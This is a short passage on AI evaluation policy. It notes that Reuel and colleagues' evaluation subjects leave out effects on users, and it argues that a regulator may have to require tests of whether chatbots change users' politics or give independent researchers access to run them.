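All seven subjects concern the models themselves or what it takes to make and run them. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations of a model's effects on people and society, which depend on how people use it. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without having measured how its users respond.

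AI laboratories are best placed to test whether a chatbot changes its users' politics, because they can randomise versions, know how they train each successor and have enough users to detect small effects. Outside researchers have more reason to publish an unwelcome result, but they usually have to pay volunteers and work through a browser. One developer in the interviews said that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. A trial of a chatbot's political effects would probably do little for sales, so a regulator may have to require it or give independent researchers the access to run it.
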